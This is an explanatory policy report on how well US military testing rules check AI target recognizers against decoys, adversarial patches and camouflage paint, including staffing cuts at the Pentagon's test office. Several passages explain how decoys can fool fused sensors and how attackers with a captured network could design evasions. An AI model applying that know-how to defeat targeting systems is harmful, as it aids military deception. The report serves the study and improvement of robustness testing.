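NIST describes two theoretical limits on such checks. Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs when they overlap with familiar ones. A decoy builder tries to create that overlap. The more a decoy's image resembles those of real tanks, the less information the check has to tell them apart.

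NutNet uses a model of what ordinary images look like to find and remove areas that do not fit. In the benchmark of patch defences, it raised average precision for detecting people in attacked images from 31% to 77%, averaged over 11 detectors. It helped much less against patches that resemble natural pictures, such as a picture of an animal.

| Patch | Average precision without a defence | With NutNet |
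|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, abstract pattern | 33.9% | 72.3% |
| T-SEA, abstract pattern | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| GNAP, natural-looking | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| DM-NAP, natural-looking | 71.2% | 81.3% |

The natural-looking patches also did much less damage even without NutNet, so it had less to repair. An attacker apparently has to weaken a patch somewhat to make it look ordinary, and a defence that forces this choice has some value.

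When the researchers photographed printed patches at distances of three to nine metres, PAD, one such check, tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture. Training on a wider range of patches helps some defences much more than others. It raised SAC's score against a type missing from its training data from 4% to 71%, but raised the score of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18% to 22%.

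The value of a recognizer's refusal to answer depends on what the enemy wants. If a drone sees a truck painted with unfamiliar stripes and passes the picture to an operator, the operator will recognize the truck. If the drone has no operator to consult and flies on, the paint has protected the truck. Refusing to answer protects against wasted missiles and wrongly attacked bystanders, but it also helps a crew that wants to hide.

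### Adding another sensor

Combining infrared images with laser or radar cut false alarms about tenfold in some US Army experiments of the 1990s, because few harmless objects fool both sensors. If 5% of warm rocks look like a tank to the infrared camera and 4% do to the radar, and the two errors are unrelated, only 0.2% will fool both. For a decoy the errors are closely related, because the same builder installs the heater and the metal reflectors. If the heater works nine times in ten and the reflectors eight times in ten, at least 70% of decoys will fool both sensors.

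Requiring two sensors to agree also makes hiding easier. If each sensor independently detects 90% of tanks, both detect the same tank 81% of the time. An enemy who reduces one sensor's rate to 10% brings the combined rate down to 9% without affecting the other sensor. A rule that accepts an alarm from either sensor avoids this, but then a decoy has to deceive only one of them.

According to NIST, experiments have found that an attack on one type of data can defeat a network that learns from several sensors, even when the other types are intact. The experiments also suggest that training such a network on ordinary data alone does not make it more robust. Adversarial training could help but may require too many resources as the number of sensor combinations grows. Other researchers have found efficient ways to attack several types of data together.

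The stronger argument for a second sensor is that decoys that fool both sensors are bulkier and more expensive, so an army can afford fewer of them. A tester cannot turn this benefit into a failure rate without knowing the enemy's budget.

### The quarrel over missile-defence decoys

The American system for shooting down intercontinental missiles has faced this problem since the 1990s. Its interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where an infrared sensor has to pick out the warhead so the vehicle can collide with it. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path.

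In June 1997 a test sensor flew past a mock warhead and a group of decoys without trying to hit anything. Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the contractor TRW, alleged that the company had exaggerated its software's ability to tell the warhead from the decoys. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied the data and argued that the sensor could not do this reliably. He also accused the Pentagon of dropping the most difficult decoys from later tests. The first attempts to hit a warhead began in 1999 and used one large balloon as a decoy, which looked quite different from the warhead in infrared. Critics said that the bright balloon might have helped the kill vehicle find the right area.

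Officials answered that early tests had to establish whether the vehicle could hit a warhead at all, and that later tests would use harder decoys. Defenders of the programme also doubted that a country with little experience of long-range missiles could build good decoys. In 2000 a group of scientists brought together by MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that such a country could do something simpler by putting the warhead inside a balloon and releasing it among many empty ones. The attacker would then not need to build decoys that resembled a warhead.

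Both sides had a point about testing. Starting with easy targets is reasonable, and no system could pass a test against a hypothetical perfect decoy. But hits against one set of decoys give a success rate only for that set. Ten hits in ten tests would put the failure rate below 26% with 95% confidence if the enemy used the same balloons, but the rate against a warhead hidden in a balloon would remain unknown. The software also relied on advance information about how the test objects should look, which a real attacker would not supply.

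Later tests have included countermeasures, but the government, understandably, keeps their details secret. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the decoys were any good.

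## Official testing rules and the capacity to carry them out

Many of the rules for military testing are public, although the results are often secret. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued two manuals relevant to learned recognizers. Manual 5000.101 covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and Manual 5000.99 covers survivability and lethality, including how an enemy might make a weapon fail.

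The programme manager, who runs a weapon's development, must obtain its certifications. A test agency in the Army, Navy or Air Force plans and runs the operational tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans, but only for programmes on the office's oversight list.

### Test images, attacks and retraining

DoD wrote Manual 5000.101 mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The manual excludes generative AI until methods for testing it mature. It therefore covers a network trained on labelled pictures of tanks, but probably not a vision-language model that names the tank in a sentence.

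The manual separates the images developers use to train and tune a network from those used to test it. Testers must keep the independent test set to themselves. This set may not share any examples with the others, and it must represent operational conditions. It must also include out-of-distribution samples, which are new kinds of examples that show how change affects the network's performance. The standard MSTAR test would hardly meet these requirements, because its training and test sets contain the same vehicles on similar ground.

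The rule still allows near copies, such as two views of the same parked van from slightly different angles. It also sets no minimum number of unfamiliar examples, so testers could include too few snow scenes to affect the overall score. DoD suggests measuring how much the test images differ from the training images, but sets no required value.

DoD also wants testers to build the independent test set from existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios. Planners would have had little reason to include zebra-striped trucks in them before photographs of such trucks appeared in 2026.

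DoD addresses deliberate deception in several passages, some worded more strongly than others. It writes in a general passage that testing "will involve" methods for measuring a model's performance, and lists robustness against adversarial inputs as an example alongside accuracy, precision and recall. It writes only that testers "may" evaluate the network itself in the presence of adversarial attacks. The strongest wording is for live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and destroys its targets. These tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

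Poisoning means tampering with the training data, and interrogation means querying a system to learn about it. Evasion covers decoys, patches and paint. In computer security, extraction often means copying a model by querying it, but the manual's glossary defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data. A programme could therefore meet this requirement without anyone trying to copy the model.

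None of these passages specifies how many attacks testers should try, how long they should spend on them, or how many successful attacks would count as a failure. A team could therefore claim to have followed the manual whether it pasted a single published patch into stored images and reported that it had tested evasion, or spent months computing patches and building decoys.

The programme manager must make the trained models available to testers, and the manual tells test organizations to seek contracts that give them the network's layout and trained parameters. The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance results, but testers could also use the parameters to compute white-box attacks.

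DoD requires a plan for retraining. Testers have to state when, how and how often the developers train the model, and which tests follow. These include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The manual does not require anyone to repeat the deception tests after every retraining, so a programme can decide that a small update needs only a quick check of ordinary accuracy. A unit that retrains its models within a week, as the US Army's 4th Infantry Division did in 2025, would rely heavily on that decision.

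Testers also have to consider what happens when engineers compress a network to run on a smaller computer. This requirement is useful for drones, because an enemy who captured one would get the compressed network, and its weak points may differ from those of the original.

After a system is fielded, testers must help monitor it, detect changes in the incoming data and make it possible to go back to an earlier version. This suits a surveillance aircraft that transmits its images, but an attack drone without a radio link cannot send testers the data they need to detect a change, such as trucks with an unfamiliar appearance.

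### Decoys and enemy access in Manual 5000.99

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) mentions decoys several times, but as protection for American systems. It requires testers to find out whether decoys, flares and jamming keep an enemy from hitting a US ship or aircraft.

Enemy decoys that draw American fire fall under the rules on lethality, which require test planners to evaluate how an enemy's countermeasures, defences and tactics affect an offensive weapon. An inflatable tank is plainly a countermeasure, so the requirement applies to a missile with a learned recognizer. But the test plan only has to describe the "testing or analysis" behind the evaluation, so a programme could apparently rely on analysis alone and never put a decoy on a range.

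The manual has two short entries on AI itself, in a table of examples. Testers should "consider" adversarial attacks on AI and data, such as data poisoning, and "consider" altered analytics. The manual is more specific about laser weapons, for which testers must measure how well the weapon detects, tracks and identifies representative targets against background clutter. The corresponding list for missiles, bombs and shells covers fragments, blast and penetration, but not target recognition.

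The rules come closer to requiring a test against a serious deceiver where they tell operational testers to represent, if applicable, the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Planning for an average enemy is therefore not enough. But these courses of action must be validated, which favours known tricks over new ones.

The other provision, on cyber attacks, requires testers to try every applicable starting condition: an attacker with no access to the system, one with both physical and virtual access, and one with virtual access only. An enemy that has captured a drone has physical access, but the manual applies these conditions to tests of computer security. A team could therefore stop after showing that it can read the files on a captured drone, without using the drone's recognition network to design a better decoy.

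### What the guidebook offers instead of comprehensive testing

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in input, they have many parameters, and developers change them quickly.

Testers of ordinary weapons often use design of experiments. They measure performance at selected points, such as camera heights of 50, 100 and 200 metres, and estimate the values in between. This works when performance changes smoothly. Physical systems can also change abruptly, as they do near the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect this. The guidebook warns that for most learned models no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. For example, a tester who tried only the slightly shrunken patch from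 the desert trial would have missed the network's weakness to the full-size patch on screen.

The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests search-based adversarial testing, in which the result of each test determines the next. Suppose a recognizer gives a truck a score of 0.7, and the truck escapes detection if its score falls below 0.5. The test program paints stripes on a simulated truck and gets 0.65. It widens them and gets 0.68, so it goes back to the first width and changes the angle. A few hundred steps like these may find a pattern that thousands of random trials would miss.

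All the tools the guidebook cites for this kind of automated search need an accredited simulation, so the search is limited by the quality of the simulated scenes. The US Army's Night Vision laboratory found that simulated scenes predict false alarms poorly.

The guidebook also recommends that testers join a programme early, partly to check what the developers are rewarding. In its example, a contractor earns a bonus if a chemical agent detector catches nearly every attack. The contractor then penalizes missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may become so common that nobody can use the detector. A similar contract for a tank recognizer could produce a recognizer that rarely misses a tank but mistakes almost any decoy for one.

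Formal methods can in some cases set a mathematical limit on a network's worst errors, though only for the changes that the proof covers.

Run-time assurance assumes that the network will sometimes fail. A less capable but more dependable program runs beside it, and a decision module selects which output to use. The module might check whether the image lies outside the range of the training images, or whether a tiny change to the image would change the network's answer.

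Suppose the network finds 90% of tanks in familiar scenes but only 20% in unfamiliar ones, and the backup program finds 50% in both. If the module notices 80% of the unfamiliar scenes and hands them to the backup, the system will find

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%

of the tanks in unfamiliar scenes, more than twice as many as the network alone. A good decoy, however, looks familiar, so the module would probably leave the decision to the network.

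Run-time assurance also gives testers more to check. The module has to recognize in real time when the network is unreliable, the switch to the backup has to be fast enough, and the backup has to work. If the backup is a human operator, testers have to allow for fatigue and response time.

A guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025 and also covers adversarial testing. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for guidance on AI test methods, has published frameworks for testing a model by itself, inside a larger system, with its human users and in operations. It also funds free test software, including HEART, which adapts IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for military testers, and NRTK, which alters images to imitate natural changes such as haze. Even with these tools, testing against adaptive attacks requires separate work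 on each recognizer.

### Directive 3000.09 and the order to revise it

Autonomous weapons need an additional review under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

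According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the first review checks that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. If the weapon cannot complete an attack in the time its commander intended, it must get new orders or break off. Reviewers also check that the test plans provide for realistic conditions, including possible adversarial action. The second review checks that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

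The directive has stronger wording on deception than either manual. It requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary would presumably study the recognizer and respond to it, as the Marines did when they hid from DARPA's detector under a cardboard box. But the directive does not specify how much this adversary knows, so the reviewers have to decide.

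Many recognizers do not go through this review. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, so a drone that steers itself to a truck marked by its pilot would not need it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, which leaves room for dispute over which weapons need the review.

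On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the president's aim as faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and national security agencies. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement about adaptive adversaries will survive.

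In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on a Senate panel's proposals. In late October, Congress was still considering its own safeguards for autonomous systems, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

### Whether any rule assumes an attacker with the model

None of these documents explicitly requires a test against an enemy who has the recognizer's parameters. The table shows how close each one comes.

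| Document | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Live fire tests must include evasion, and testers should get the trained parameters | Whether testers must use the parameters to compute attacks |
| Manual 5000.99 | Cyber testers must try attacks with physical access where it applies | Whether they must use a captured network to design patches or decoys |
| 2025 guidebook | Testers should search for the worst case | Everything, because it is only advice |
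| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must work against adaptive adversaries | How much the adversary knows |

A determined test director could combine these provisions into a demanding trial. The red team would receive the parameters and, say, three months to prepare patches, paint and decoys. Crews would then drive real vehicles past the sensor while testers counted misses and false alarms. The result would be far more informative than a score on stored images.

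Classified test plans may already require such a trial. A general rule would still be useful, because it would also bind programmes whose managers are short of time and would rather skip it.

Public allied rules do not fill the gap. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing the safety, security and robustness of each application within its defined uses, throughout its life. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain endorsed, contains a similar commitment but is not legally binding. Neither document specifies what testers should assume an attacker knows. Britain's 2024 defence directive on AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers accountable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the ministry. This helps to settle who is responsible for a certificate,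 but not how hard testers must try to break the recognizer before it is certified.

### The argument for faster fielding

The Pentagon's leaders see slow procurement as the greater danger. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026) explains in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology.

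This argument is especially strong for recognizers. If the enemy repaints its trucks every few weeks and approving a retrained network takes six months, the approved network will always be out of date. Early use also produces pictures of real camouflage and decoys, which a test range cannot easily supply. Since no affordable test programme can cover every trick, waiting for complete proof would mean never fielding a recognizer.

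But if a force fields a recognizer without knowing its weak points, the enemy may find them first. A force can also retrain quickly without giving up independent testing, because testers can check a new network within days if they already have the test images, tools and staff.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has argued for testing that is both faster and more thorough. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that testers help plan purchases and that testing take place in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. The following August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13 (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

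### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He argued that some of the office's functions "do not support operational agility or resource efficiency". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year (Military Times, 2025).

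GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts before and after the cuts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
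| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts give different starting numbers. Military Times counted 82 civilians in the office before the cut, while Warren and Norcross, citing another page of the GAO report, say authorized posts fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) similarly reports a loss of nearly 100 posts. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian posts, and by January 2026 it had regained only 15.

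DOT&E also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173, but each of the remaining staff still has more to do. The four warfare areas previously had 62 civilian posts, or about four programmes per post. In January 2026 they had 28, or about six programmes per post. This measure is rough because it leaves out military staff and assumes that a rifle takes as much work to oversee as a missile-defence system. The land area, which would presumably oversee a recognizer on an armoured vehicle, has recovered least, with 5 of its former 19 posts.

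The loss of specialists may matter more than the workload. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), officers who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. An officer trained to judge the blast tests of a warhead may not notice that a recognizer's test images show the same wrecks as its training images. The officers also warned that the cuts make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their warning is testimony from people who had just lost many colleagues rather than a count of defective weapons, but they are best placed to know which checks they no longer make.

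The reorganization also interrupted a support contract, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Reviewers of a recognizer need both data access and secure workspace, because the test consists largely of data and the most realistic images of enemy vehicles and decoys are likely to be classified.

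A growing share of weapons may bypass DOT&E through the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Its officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. The live fire rules in Manual 5000.101 contain the firmest requirement to test evasion, so a recognizer that skipped those tests might not face a serious attempt to deceive it.

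The Pentagon is also short of policy staff. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The removal of the test office's reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия*, a Ukrainian news report, attributes the removal to fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data.

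POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the removed files on the same website, and it has since posted links to the reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation. Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires an unclassified report and that all the removed reports were unclassified from the start.

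The security concern has some basis. Software could search 25 volumes for every mention of a weak sensor much faster than an analyst could, and an enemy could use a report that named the scenes in which a recognizer fails to decide where to park its vehicles. But a report can disclose a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. DOT&E's 1998 entry on the Sensor Fuzed Weapon disclosed the new sensor's problems but did not name the countermeasures that sensor was meant to defeat.
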